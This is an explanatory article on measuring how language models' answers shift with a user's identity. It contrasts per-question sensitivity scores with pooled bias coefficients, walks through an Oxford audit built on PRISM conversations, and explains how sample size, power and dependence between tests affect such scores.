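# Measuring how a language model's answers change with the user's identity: per-question sensitivity scores and pooled bias coefficients

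## What an identity audit compares

An identity audit tests whether a language model answers people differently depending on who they are. Auditors ask the model the same questions many times and change only the identity cue, the part of the prompt that states or suggests the user's race, gender, age or other identity. They then compare the answers for one group with those for a reference group, often White or male users. Individual users can't make this comparison because they see only the answers to their own questions.

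Suppose two prompts describe the same cough and ask whether to see a doctor. They are identical except that one says the user is a woman and the other says the user is a man. An auditor will want to know whether the answer changes, and whether answers to many such questions change in the same direction, so that the model tells women to see a doctor more often than men, or less often. A model's answers can change with the user's gender on many questions even if it recommends a doctor equally often to women and men overall.

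### The effect on one question, and on many

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so its response to a yes/no question is really a probability of "yes". Write p_q(group) for the probability that the model gives a chosen answer to question q when the user belongs to the group under study, and p_q(reference) for the same probability with a user from the reference group. The question-level effect is the difference:

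d_q = p_q(group) − p_q(reference)

Over Q questions, two numbers summarise these effects. One is their average, b. The other is their spread, t, which is the standard deviation of the effects around that average:

b = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_Q) / Q

t = √{[(d_1 − b)² + (d_2 − b)² + … + (d_Q − b)²] / Q}

Four invented questions show how far apart the two can be.

| Question | Probability of "yes", reference user | Probability of "yes", other user | d_q |
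|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

Both users get "yes" with an average probability of 0.55, so b is zero. But identity changes the probability of "yes" on every question, and t is about 0.079. In general, the average of the squared effects equals b² + t², so the effects are all zero only if b and t are both zero. The average effect is zero whenever b is zero, even if t is not.

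The signs in the table depend on which answer the auditors count. Suppose "yes" is good for the user in questions 1 and 3 but bad in questions 2 and 4 (for example, "Can this wait until next month?"). If the auditors count the favourable answer instead of "yes", the effects become +0.10, +0.10, +0.05 and +0.05. Now b is 0.075 and t is only 0.025, although the model's answers are the same. Direction coding is the rule for which answer counts as favourable, liberal and so on, and any average across questions depends on it.

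### No effect anywhere, or no effect on average

Jerzy Neyman and R. A. Fisher had a lasting falling-out over this distinction, starting in 1935, when Neyman presented a paper on crop experiments to the Royal Statistical Society. Neyman wanted to test whether two treatments, such as fertilisers, gave equal yields on average over a whole field. Fisher, whose methods the paper criticised, had in mind the stronger hypothesis that the treatment made no difference on any plot. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (Sabbaghi and Rubin, 2014) reprints the exchange. Neyman thought it "immaterial whether any two varieties react a little differently" to local soil. Fisher allowed that Neyman's question might be "more important than the one I have proposed", but complained that Neyman had misunderstood what the test was for.

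Sabbaghi and Rubin give an example with four plots. Under one treatment the plots yield 10, 10, 20 and 30; under the other they yield 15, 2, 3 and 50. Both sets add up to 70, so Neyman's hypothesis holds, but Fisher's fails on every plot. In an identity audit, questions correspond to plots and the identity cue to the treatment. Fisher's hypothesis becomes d_q = 0 for every question, and Neyman's becomes b = 0.

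Fisher's and Neyman's hypotheses suit different purposes. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne, whom Sabbaghi and Rubin quote, preferred Fisher's for fundamental research, where a scientist wants to find out whether treatments work differently on different plots and then explain why. He thought Neyman's suitable for practical trials that answer a specific question about a particular batch of material. Similarly, an auditor tests Fisher's hypothesis when asking whether a model reacts at all to identity where it should be irrelevant, and Neyman's when asking whether a group is worse off overall.

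Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, explains that Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, and that the two are equivalent only if the effect is the same for every unit. In a field trial or a drug trial, nobody can observe the effect on one unit, because each unit gets either the treatment or the control. The spread of the effects therefore can't be observed either. But an auditor of a language model can ask the same model the same question with both identity cues, as often as the budget allows, and estimate each d_q separately.

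Anything that refutes Neyman's hypothesis of "no average effect" also refutes Fisher's hypothesis of "no effect anywhere", but a test of Fisher's hypothesis can fail to reject it even when a test of Neyman's rejects. In one of Ding's simulations, with 100 units and a treatment effect that varied between them, the usual test of Neyman's hypothesis rejected it in 70 of 1,000 randomised trials, while a test of Fisher's hypothesis rejected it in only 8. Both tests used the difference in averages but estimated its variability differently. So an auditor who fails to reject "no effect anywhere" has not shown that the user's identity has no effect on the model's answers.

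Rejecting Fisher's hypothesis also does not show that an effect is predictably positive or negative, though it does give a researcher a reason to look further. This is the standard view, as stated in *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (2016).

The closest precedent is the résumé audit of human employers, in which economists send fictitious applications to real job advertisements and vary the applicant's name. In a well-known audit, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) found that callback rates were on average about 50% higher for distinctively white names than for distinctively black ones. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, reanalyzed that experiment and two later ones, giving each job its own pair of callback probabilities, one per group. They defined a job as discriminating if its two probabilities differ. Across the three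 datasets, the standard deviation of the job-level gaps was roughly twice the average gap; in the notation above, t was about twice the size of b. In the two later studies, most firms barely discriminated and a few discriminated very heavily, so the average described few employers well.

### Fairness to a person and between groups

Computer scientists who study fair decisions draw a similar line. Demographic parity, one standard of group fairness, requires a system to give the favourable decision at the same rate in each group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a standard for the individual case: a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let A stand for the protected attribute, X for the other observed facts about the person, U for background factors that A does not influence, and Ŷ for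 the decision. Counterfactual fairness requires that

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other possible value a′. The arrow means "set A to this value and let the consequences follow".

When a counterfactual changes a person's identity, the consequences of that change are the important part. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them even though it never looks at race. The counterfactual reveals this because changing a person's race while holding their driving temperament fixed may change the colour of their car, and therefore the price they are charged.

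An audit that only swaps "I am a man" for "I am a woman" in the prompt is therefore narrower than the full definition. If women and men tend to describe a symptom in different words, and the model's answers depend on the wording, the audit will not detect the resulting difference in answers.

*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) surveyed 146 papers and showed how language researchers had turned these ideas into metrics. A group metric computes one score over all the sentences that mention each group, then compares the groups' scores. A counterfactual metric compares versions of the same sentence ("I like Anna", "I like Adam") before averaging over sentences. On the four questions above, the difference between the groups' averages is zero, but the average size of the gap within a question is 0.075.

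Gaps computed within each question still cancel when averaged if they keep their plus and minus signs, so counterfactual metrics can miss the same differences as group metrics. Dropping the signs prevents this but also discards the direction of the gaps. Of the 15 existing metrics in the survey that work for more than two groups, only two kept the sign, and Czarnowska and colleagues recommend using at least one that does. An even cruder measure counts changed decisions. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes an "Unfairness Score", the fraction of people whose predicted label would change if their demographic information did. Auditors of language models call the equivalent share of changed answers the flip rate.

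Researchers dispute how far the individual and group standards differ. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm that meets the counterfactual standard also meets demographic parity, and that any algorithm that meets demographic parity can be trivially modified to meet the counterfactual standard. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. That dispute concerns decisions about a population of people. For a fixed list of questions, the standards clearly differ, since the four effects in the table together satisfy b = 0 but each violates d_q = 0. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of measure do not rest on rival principles, and that the apparent conflict arises from applying them without asking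 where the unfairness in a given setting comes from.

### The cue and the question

Auditors have to decide how the model will learn who the user is. A stated identity names the group, as in "I am a Black woman". An implied identity leaves the model to infer the group from a name, a dialect, a club the user mentions or an earlier conversation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tested two models with three user profiles (Black, Singaporean and White), signalled each profile either by dialect or by an explicit declaration, and collected more than 24,000 responses on four sensitive topics. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that conclusions about group differences can change with the cue.

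Auditors also have to choose questions, which is difficult because some users want an answer that fits who they are. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods, and the chatbots tended to recommend places with more people of the user's race. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may welcome that, but the chatbots also did it, less strongly, for users who had only mentioned something associated with a group.

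In other cases, the facts require different treatment. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the US military draft applies only to men, and that a shop with a no-headgear rule may refuse a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed rested on the idea that equal treatment is always right. A model that ignored all group differences could score perfectly on those benchmarks while giving wrong answers about the law.

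Auditors avoid this problem by asking questions whose right answer should not depend on the user. Medical questions need some care because age or sex can change what a symptom means; Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, had a doctor check their questions. With such questions, any nonzero d_q is a fault, whichever group it favours, and auditors don't have to decide how much personalization is welcome. However, the audit measures only consistency, so a model that wrongly tells every user to stay at home would pass.

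### The statistics in brief

Auditors who work from sampled answers can only estimate p_q. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 60% of 400 runs with one cue and in 50% of 400 runs with the other. The estimate of d_q is 0.10. Its standard error, the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if the auditors repeated the whole exercise, is 0.035. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.03 to 0.17. Over many valid uses of the method, 95% of such intervals contain the true value. Readers often credit a single interval with more certainty than that, according to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

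The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true difference and every other assumption of the analysis held. In the example it is about 0.004. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 ways of misreading these quantities. Two matter a good deal for audits: treating the p-value as the probability that there is no effect, and taking a small p-value to mean a large effect. With 100 runs per cue instead of 400, the same gap of 0.10 would have a p-value of about 0.15. Conversely, a relatively small effect can have a very small p-value. In the tests by Czarnowska and colleagues, nationality affected the models least, but its p-value on one model was still below one in a trillion.

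Regressions on yes/no answers usually work in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer. If identity adds a small coefficient c to the log odds, it moves the probability by about c × p(1 − p). A coefficient of 0.10 therefore adds 2.5 percentage points to a probability of 0.50, but only about half a point to one of 0.95. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) uses the example of a coefficient of 1.61, which multiplies the odds by five. That raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.83, but one of 0.90 only to 0.98. So even if identity shifts the log odds equally on every question, the effects d_q will differ between questions.

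A mixed model is a regression that estimates an average effect while allowing for variation between people, questions or other groupings. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, explain it with invented data on ten people who take a memory test at 65 and again at 75. Scores fall by 3.3 points on average, but the starting scores range from 21 to 56, and two people improve. The model accounts for these differences with a random intercept, which lets each person have their own level, and a random slope, which lets the change vary from person to person.

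In an identity audit, questions can play the part of those ten people. With g equal to 1 for the group and 0 for the reference group, the model is

log odds of the chosen answer to question q = a + u_q + (c + v_q) × g

Here a is the typical log odds for a reference user. The random intercept u_q accounts for some questions getting more "yes" answers than others for every user, and the random slope v_q accounts for identity having a larger or opposite effect on some questions. The coefficient c corresponds to b on the log-odds scale, and the standard deviation of v_q corresponds to t.

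## The Oxford study that reports both scores

Kearney and colleagues at Oxford fitted mixed models of this kind to the answers of two language models and reported two results for each group of users. The sensitivity score is the share of questions on which the group's answers differ significantly from the reference group's. The bias coefficient estimates how far the group's answers to all the questions in one domain lean in a chosen direction. The audit first appeared in July 2025 and covers five domains: medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries.

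The researchers used real conversations as the identity cue. They took a transcript of someone talking to a chatbot, appended one of their own questions as if the same person had asked it, and recorded the model's answer. Earlier audits of how people write had mostly compared African American Vernacular English with standard American English, and often inserted the dialect into prompts unnaturally. The Oxford researchers wanted to cover the ordinary differences in how people write to chatbots.

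### The conversations

The transcripts come from PRISM, a public dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, and most went on to talk to chatbots. The researchers asked for six conversations each: two about anything, two about something that mattered to the participant or reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four chatbots replied to each opening message, and the participant carried on with the one they rated highest. 1,396 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots: 3,113 on any topic, 2,460 on values and 2,438 on controversies.

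Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, give a few examples of the conversations. One person wants to pay off credit card debt, another asks why racism persists in the workplace, and a third asks how to open a portal to another dimension. They note that such conversations very rarely mention the user's demographics explicitly, so the model in this audit would mostly have to infer the user's identity. Kearney and colleagues accept that some users may have stated their identity, but they did not count how many. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* is one of several later works that reuse their questions.

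Kirk and colleagues report that participants' messages averaged 13 words and chatbots' replies averaged 89. Most of the text before each question therefore came from a chatbot, so the Oxford researchers later had to account for differences between the 21 chatbots.

Participants described their ethnicity in their own words, and Kirk and colleagues sorted the 264 different descriptions into broad categories. Of the 1,500 people surveyed, 969 were White, 122 Black, 122 Hispanic, 95 Asian and 68 of mixed ethnicity. By gender, 757 were male, 718 female and 21 non-binary. Participants who went on to talk to the chatbots averaged between five and six conversations each, so the non-binary group probably supplied only about 120 of the 8,011 conversations.

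Kearney and colleagues point out that the vast majority of the Black participants came from Africa. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa. The results for Black users are therefore not mainly about Black Americans, although the questions concern American law, benefits and politics. The groups also chose somewhat different topics. For example, women and non-binary participants brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, so a group's conversations reflect its interests as well as its way of writing.

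### The questions

The researchers wrote 534 questions, all in the first person, whose answers should not depend on who is asking.

| Domain | Questions | What the user describes or asks | Answer that the bias coefficient counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 102 | A symptom, how long it has lasted, and whether to seek care | Seek medical help |
| Legal | 100 | A legal problem and the U.S. city where the user lives | The answer that favours the user over the other party |
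| Benefits | 100 | The facts that decide eligibility for one of 50 U.S. benefits | The user is eligible |
| Political | 132 | A factual question on a politically charged topic | The answer closer to a liberal worldview |
| Salary | 100 | A job offer, with the user's education and experience | None; the answer is a sum in dollars |

They put every conversation in front of every question, which made about 4.3 million prompts per model. The models were Meta's Llama3 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion. Both are openly available and performed fairly well compared with other chatbots of the time.

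ChatGPT helped write the benefits, political and salary questions, and the researchers checked its output. Each benefit appears twice, once for a user who qualifies and once for a user who doesn't. Some of the political questions have disputed answers, such as whether school vouchers improve students' performance, but the audit measures only how consistent the answers are.

The medical and legal questions went through an extra step. For each symptom, the researchers tried several durations and four ways of asking: whether to go to the doctor, go to the emergency room, ignore the symptom or treat it at home. They kept the combination about which the model was most uncertain. For each legal problem, they likewise kept the city that left the model most uncertain. Their measure of uncertainty was entropy, which for a yes/no answer with probability p of "yes" is

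H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy peaks at 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to about 0.47 when p is 0.9. The procedure therefore tends to select questions on which the model is close to evenly split, where a given change in log odds changes the probability most. The researchers ran it separately for each model, so Llama3 and Qwen3 were tested on the same symptoms and legal problems but not always the same questions.

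### From an answer to a probability

Kearney and colleagues read the probability of "yes" directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated answers. They added up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "YES", did the same for "No", and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. They left out any question where the totals summed to less than 0.95 before rescaling, which rarely happened.

Suppose the question is whether to treat a symptom at home, and the model gives the three forms of "yes" a total probability of 0.57 and the three forms of "no" a total of 0.41. These add up to 0.98, which is high enough to keep the question, and the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.57/0.98, or about 0.58. The bias coefficient counts advice to seek help, so it uses the rescaled probability of "no", about 0.42.

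Salary answers are numbers, so the researchers generated one reply per prompt at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word.

Each conversation therefore contributes one number per question, and random variation between repeated runs hardly affects the yes/no results. The statistical uncertainty comes from differences between the conversations. Two men can get quite different probabilities for the same question because they talked about different things beforehand, and the regressions have to separate any difference between women and men from this variation. The audit compares conversations held by different people, rather than changing only the stated identity in a fixed prompt, for example from "I am a man" to "I am a woman".

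Ordinary logistic regression works on yes/no outcomes, but the outcome here is a probability. The researchers used beta regression, which assumes that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimates how the average differs between groups. They used a logit link, so the predictors add to the log odds of the average and the coefficients are on the log-odds scale. Smithson and Verkuilen (2006), in *A better lemon squeezer?*, describe this part of the method as analogous to logistic regression.

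A beta distribution can't handle values of exactly 0 or 1. The usual remedy, which *Beta Regression in R* also describes, is to pull every value y slightly towards the middle:

y′ = [y × (n − 1) + 0.5] / n

Here n is normally the sample size, but Kearney and colleagues set it to 10,000, so a probability of 0 becomes 0.00005 and a probability of 1 becomes 0.99995. For salaries they used an ordinary linear model, whose coefficients are in dollars.

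### Sensitivity: one regression per question

To calculate the sensitivity score, the researchers analysed each question separately. For a comparison of one group with the reference group, the regression for question q has the form

log odds of "yes" = a_q + c_q × g + controls + r_user + r_chatbot

As before, g is 1 for the group and 0 for the reference group, and c_q is the effect of belonging to the group on this question. The random effect r_user accounts for several conversations coming from the same person, and the random effect r_chatbot accounts for differences between the chatbots in the earlier conversations.

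Every regression controls for the type of conversation (free, values or controversy), and the other controls depend on the identity category. The gender regression also controls for age and ethnicity, and the ethnicity regression for age and gender. The region-of-birth regression controls for age and gender but not ethnicity, because being Black and being from Africa overlap so heavily in PRISM that their effects would be hard to separate. The religion regression has no other controls.

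If the p-value for c_q is below 0.05, the model counts as sensitive to that identity on that question. The score is a simple share:

sensitivity score = number of questions with p < 0.05 / number of questions

A question counts the same whether the effect is large or small, and whichever way it points.

Some of the regressions failed to converge, meaning the fitting procedure did not settle on a reliable estimate. Most failures occurred where a model gave almost the same answer after every conversation, leaving little variation to explain. The researchers counted these questions as not sensitive and kept them in the score's denominator.

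With seven identity categories and 534 questions, the procedure requires more than 3,700 regressions per model, most of which test several groups at once. Running that many tests is expected to produce some false positives. The methods section describes no multiple-testing correction, which would account for them by setting a stricter threshold for significance.

### Bias: one regression per domain

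The bias coefficient requires direction coding, which records what a "yes" means for each question. In the benefits questions, for example, "yes" is good news in reply to "Am I eligible?" but not to "Is there anything that might disqualify me?" For the political questions, ChatGPT labelled each one by whether a liberal or a conservative would be more likely to say "yes", and the researchers checked the labels.

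They also designed each set of questions so that "yes" and "no" were uncorrelated with the counted direction. Otherwise, a model that was more inclined to say "yes" to one group, whatever the question, could appear to favour that group.

They then pooled all the questions in a domain and fitted one regression for each model and identity category:

log odds of the counted answer = a + u_q + c × g + controls + r_chatbot

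The bias coefficient is c. The regression includes a random intercept u_q for each question, but no random slope v_q appears in the methods section. The researchers dropped the random effect for the user because its estimated variance was often below one ten-millionth and it interfered with convergence. In the medical domain, the pooled regression for each model uses up to about 817,000 probabilities, all from the same 1,396 people.

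### What the scores showed

Both models had high sensitivity scores. The scores exceeded 50% in some domains for Black users compared with White users, and for women compared with men. Llama3's score for Black users on the medical questions was a little under 50%, or roughly 50 of the 102 questions. Scores for age, religion, region of birth and region of residence also reached 50% or more in some cases.

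Scores for non-binary users were lower, at around 10 to 20% across the domains. Differences are harder to detect in such a small group, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models treated non-binary users more like men.

Neither model was more sensitive overall. Llama3 had higher scores than Qwen3 on medical questions, though the evidence for this was modest (p ≈ 0.039). Qwen3 had much higher scores on political and benefits questions (p < 10⁻⁶).

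The bias coefficients show which way the answers leaned. The table lists the patterns that Kearney and colleagues highlight, with a dash where they highlight none.

| Domain | Ethnicity, compared with White users | Gender, compared with men | Older users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Both models tended to recommend care more often to non-White users, but less often to users of mixed ethnicity | Qwen3 recommended care less often to non-binary users | Recommended care less often |
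| Legal | Qwen3 gave more favourable answers to Black users and less favourable ones to users of mixed ethnicity | Llama3 gave more favourable answers to women and non-binary users | — |
| Benefits | — | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible | — |
| Political | Both models gave more liberal answers to Hispanic users and more conservative ones to Black users | Both models gave more liberal answers to women and non-binary users | More conservative answers |
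| Salary | Both models suggested lower salaries to non-White users, including those of mixed ethnicity | Llama3 suggested higher salaries to women, and Qwen3 to non-binary users | Lower salaries |

No group did consistently better or worse. Women got more favourable legal answers and higher salary suggestions from Llama3, but both models were less likely to tell them that they qualified for benefits. The paper's abstract says that language models recommend higher salaries for women than for men, but the detailed results report this only for Llama3.

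The researchers also correlated the two models' bias coefficients across identity groups to check whether the biases ran in the same direction. The correlation was 0.68 for medical questions and 0.81 for political ones, so a group that got more liberal answers from Llama3 generally got them from Qwen3 too. For legal questions it was −0.52, so groups that Llama3 favoured tended to do worse with Qwen3. Kearney and colleagues suggest that some patterns of bias may persist across models. The positive correlations support this, but both models were given the same 8,011 conversations, so something else in the text, such as its topic, could also have affected their answers in similar ways.

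### How large the differences are

The largest average salary difference was just over $400, or about half of one percent of an $80,000 offer. Neplenbroek and colleagues, who largely reproduced the evaluation in 2026, point out that for the other four domains the Oxford paper plots coefficients in log odds but mainly discusses their direction.

In the main charts for gender and ethnicity, the scales carry no mark beyond 0.10 log odds in either direction. Multiplied by p(1 − p), as before, coefficients in this range give the following changes in probability:

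| Coefficient (log odds) | Change from a probability of 0.5 | Change from a probability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 percentage points | 0.18 percentage points |
| 0.05 | 1.25 percentage points | 0.45 percentage points |
| 0.10 | 2.50 percentage points | 0.90 percentage points |

The change is greatest at a probability of 0.5, where it equals a quarter of the coefficient. Course slides titled *Logistic regression* call this the "divide by 4 rule".

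If the model gives reference users the counted answer with probability 0.5, a coefficient of 0.05 means that about 500 of 1,000 reference users would get that answer, compared with about 512 or 513 of 1,000 users in the other group. If the probability for reference users were 0.9, the numbers would be 900 and about 904. These figures assume that the model samples its answers according to these probabilities. If it always gives the more probable answer, a shift of this size changes the answer only when it moves the probability across 0.5.

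The conversion applies only to the average effect across a domain. Effects on single questions could be much larger and partly cancel out in the average, and the sensitivity scores don't measure their size. A score of 50% could therefore come from many tiny differences or many substantial ones.

### Limitations that the researchers state

Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts differ from normal use in several ways. The subject often changes abruptly between the conversation and the question, for example from religion to a sore throat. Every user also asks the question in the same words, whereas real users would phrase it differently and might reveal more about themselves in doing so. Bias in real use could therefore be greater or smaller than in the audit.

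The researchers would have preferred to use only the conversations on freely chosen topics, but there were too few of them, so they included all three types and controlled for conversation type.

The audit did not test which features of a conversation affected the answers, so it can't show whether a model responded to grammar, word choice or a direct statement of identity. The paper's introduction attributes the differences in medical advice to the model's hidden inferences about who the user is, but the audit measured a difference between groups' conversations and did not test whether the models had inferred the users' identities.

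The researchers also restricted answers to "yes", "no" or a single number, which kept costs down but left out the explanations, warnings and follow-up questions that chatbots normally give. They call for audits of longer answers, combinations of identities, and more models, including models with different amounts of safety training. The regressions estimate the effects of being Black and of being a woman separately, so they can't show whether the answers Black women get differ from what the two effects together would predict.

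## Counting the questions with a significant difference

A model that ignored identity completely would still have a sensitivity score of about 5%, because a test at the 0.05 level gives a false alarm on one unaffected question in 20. A model that reacted to identity on every question could score 15%, 50% or nearly 100%, depending on how much data the auditor collected. One formula covers all these cases:

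expected score = (share of questions truly affected × average power) + (share unaffected × 0.05)

A question is affected if its question-level effect d_q is not zero. Power is the probability that a test gives p < 0.05 when there is a real effect. It differs from question to question, so the formula uses the average over the affected ones. The last term accounts for false alarms. Psychologists who study publication bias also use the share of all tests that come out significant, which Bartoš and Schimmack call the "expected discovery rate" in *Z-curve 2.0*.

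Suppose identity affects the answers to 40 of 100 questions and the average power is 60%. The auditor can expect significant differences on 24 of the affected questions and 3 of the other 60, for a score of 27%. The score would also be 27% if identity affected all 100 questions and the power were 27%, or if it affected only 23 questions and the tests detected every effect.

Power can't exceed 100%, and this puts a floor under the share of questions affected:

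smallest share affected = (score − 0.05) / 0.95

It also puts a ceiling on the share of hits that are false alarms. The psychology blog Replication Index credits this second formula to Sorić:

largest share of hits that are false = (1/score − 1) × 0.05/0.95

| Sensitivity score | Smallest share of questions affected | Largest share of hits that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47% |
| 20% | 16% | 21% |
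| 50% | 47% | 5% |

Kearney and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing, but this hardly matters for their highest scores. At a score of 50%, only about one in 20 of the significant differences should be a false positive. For non-binary users, whose scores were around 10 to 20%, between a fifth and almost half could be false positives. The share of questions affected has no upper limit in either case, because tests with low power could miss effects on all the remaining questions.

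### False alarms that come together

These bounds apply to the expected score, and the actual count will differ from it by chance. If identity affects none of 100 questions and the tests are independent, the number of hits has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. Ten or more hits would occur about 3% of the time.

The tests in the Oxford audit are not independent, because the same conversations come before every question. Suppose that several women in the dataset happened to talk about illness, and that such talk makes a model more inclined to recommend a doctor whatever the symptom. The p-values on dozens of medical questions would all fall together. With a different set of women, there might be hardly any hits. The mean is still 5, but the count varies more. If ρ is the average correlation between a hit on one question and a hit on another, then

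variance of the count = 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 99ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 2.2 to 5.3, and a correlation of 0.10 raises it to 7.2. Fifteen hits out of 100 would then be unremarkable. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, likewise argues that in genetic studies, which test huge numbers of hypotheses on a few samples, dependence between the tests greatly affects the variance and makes the formula for independent tests inadequate.

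Auditors don't have to guess the correlation. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2005), in *Lower bounds for the number of false null hypotheses for multiple testing*, describe a method that works whatever the dependence between the tests. Applied to an identity audit, it goes like this:

1. Keep each person's conversations together with all the answers that the model gave after them.
2. Shuffle the identity labels among the people, so that each group keeps its size but has random members.
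3. Run the test for every question again and count the p-values below 0.05.
4. Repeat this many times, say 1,000.

The shuffled data keep the dependence between questions, because each person's answers stay together, but the labels carry no information. The 1,000 counts therefore show how much the score varies when identity has no effect. If the real count is higher than 95% of them, the auditor can reject the hypothesis that identity has no effect on any question.

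Auditors have to shuffle the identity labels between people, not between conversations, because the method requires independent observations and one person's conversations resemble each other. If the audit controls for age and ethnicity, it is safer to shuffle only among people who are similar in both. Otherwise, if women in the dataset are older than men on average, shuffling the gender labels would also break the link between gender and age.

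Shuffling also helps when groups are small. The usual formulas for p-values rely on large samples, and with only 21 non-binary participants the true false-alarm rate may not be 5%. The shuffled counts reflect the true rate, whatever it is. The method needs no further answers from the model, but it requires rerunning hundreds of regressions 1,000 times. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that raw test statistics work as well as p-values, so auditors could use something quicker than a mixed model, such as the difference between group averages.

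The same shuffles give a lower bound on the number of affected questions. Suppose 48 questions show a significant difference in the real data, and 95% of the shuffles produce 16 or fewer. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the groups' answers differ on at least 48 − 16 = 32 questions. Meinshausen and Bühlmann search over all significance thresholds, not just 0.05, which requires subtracting a larger allowance for chance differences. One of their examples is extreme rainfall in the Alps. Even if no single weather station shows a significant trend after correction for the number of tests, the method can still give a minimum number of stations where extreme rainfall is increasing.

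### Larger groups get higher scores

Imagine a model for which identity changes the probability of "yes" by 0.02 on every question. The answers also vary between conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the auditor has n independent conversations per group, the standard error of the estimated difference is

0.10 × √(2/n)

With 100 conversations per group, the standard error is 0.0141, so the true effect is 1.41 standard errors. A result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in about 29% of tests.

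| Conversations per group | Standard error | True effect in standard errors | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0283 | 0.71 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.0141 | 1.41 | 29% |
| 400 | 0.0071 | 2.83 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 4.47 | 99% |

The model and its bias are the same in every row. An effect of 0.002, a tenth as large, would also give a score of 99% with 100,000 conversations per group. Effects of exactly zero are probably rare, because almost any difference in what people wrote will shift the model's probabilities a little. If so, a big enough audit would give nearly any model a score close to 100%.

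When groups differ in size, as they do in most datasets, the standard error is 0.10 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) and depends mostly on the smaller group. If conversations in the PRISM dataset are divided in proportion to participants, men supplied about 4,000, women about 3,800 and non-binary people about 110. The standard error for comparisons with men is therefore about four times as large for non-binary users as for women. If the effect on every question were just large enough to give women a score of 50%, the same effect would give non-binary users a score of about 7%. Their actual scores were 10 to 20%. Unless many of those significant differences are false positives, the models' answers to non-binary users probably differed from their answers to men by at least as much as their answers to women did.

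Group size also affects the comparison between Black users and women. Both groups had scores above 50% in some domains, but PRISM has 122 Black participants and 718 women. If answers vary equally between conversations in all the groups, the standard error for Black users compared with White users is about 1.8 times that for women compared with men, so the typical effect for Black users has to be about 1.8 times as large for the two groups to get the same score.

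Readers also cannot compare scores between audits of different sizes. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a follow-up with 530 participants, of whom 50 were Black, 336 White and 5 non-binary. If an effect gave Black users a score of 50% in the full dataset, the same effect would give them about 24% in an audit the size of the follow-up, with the same number of conversations per person. Someone who compared the two scores might wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

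An auditor who wants comparable scores could draw the same number of people at random from every group, but with PRISM this would leave 21 people per group and discard most of the data. Reporting the estimated effects with their standard errors is better, because a larger sample makes the estimates more precise without making them systematically larger.

### The choice of questions

The score also depends on how close the model's answer probabilities are to 0 or 1. Suppose an audit samples 1,000 yes/no answers per group, and identity adds 0.2 to the log odds of "yes". If the model is evenly split, the probability of "yes" changes by about 5 percentage points and the test has a power of 61%. If the probability is already 0.95, it changes by only about 1 point. The random variation in the answers is also smaller, but it shrinks less than the effect does, so the power drops to 16%.

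Kearney and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so they avoided this kind of sampling noise. If identity and the rest of the conversation both act on the log odds, then the effect of identity and the variation around it shrink together when answers are nearly constant, and the test doesn't necessarily lose power. But near-constant answers lowered the Oxford scores in another way, because they could keep a question's regression from converging, and the researchers counted such questions as not sensitive.

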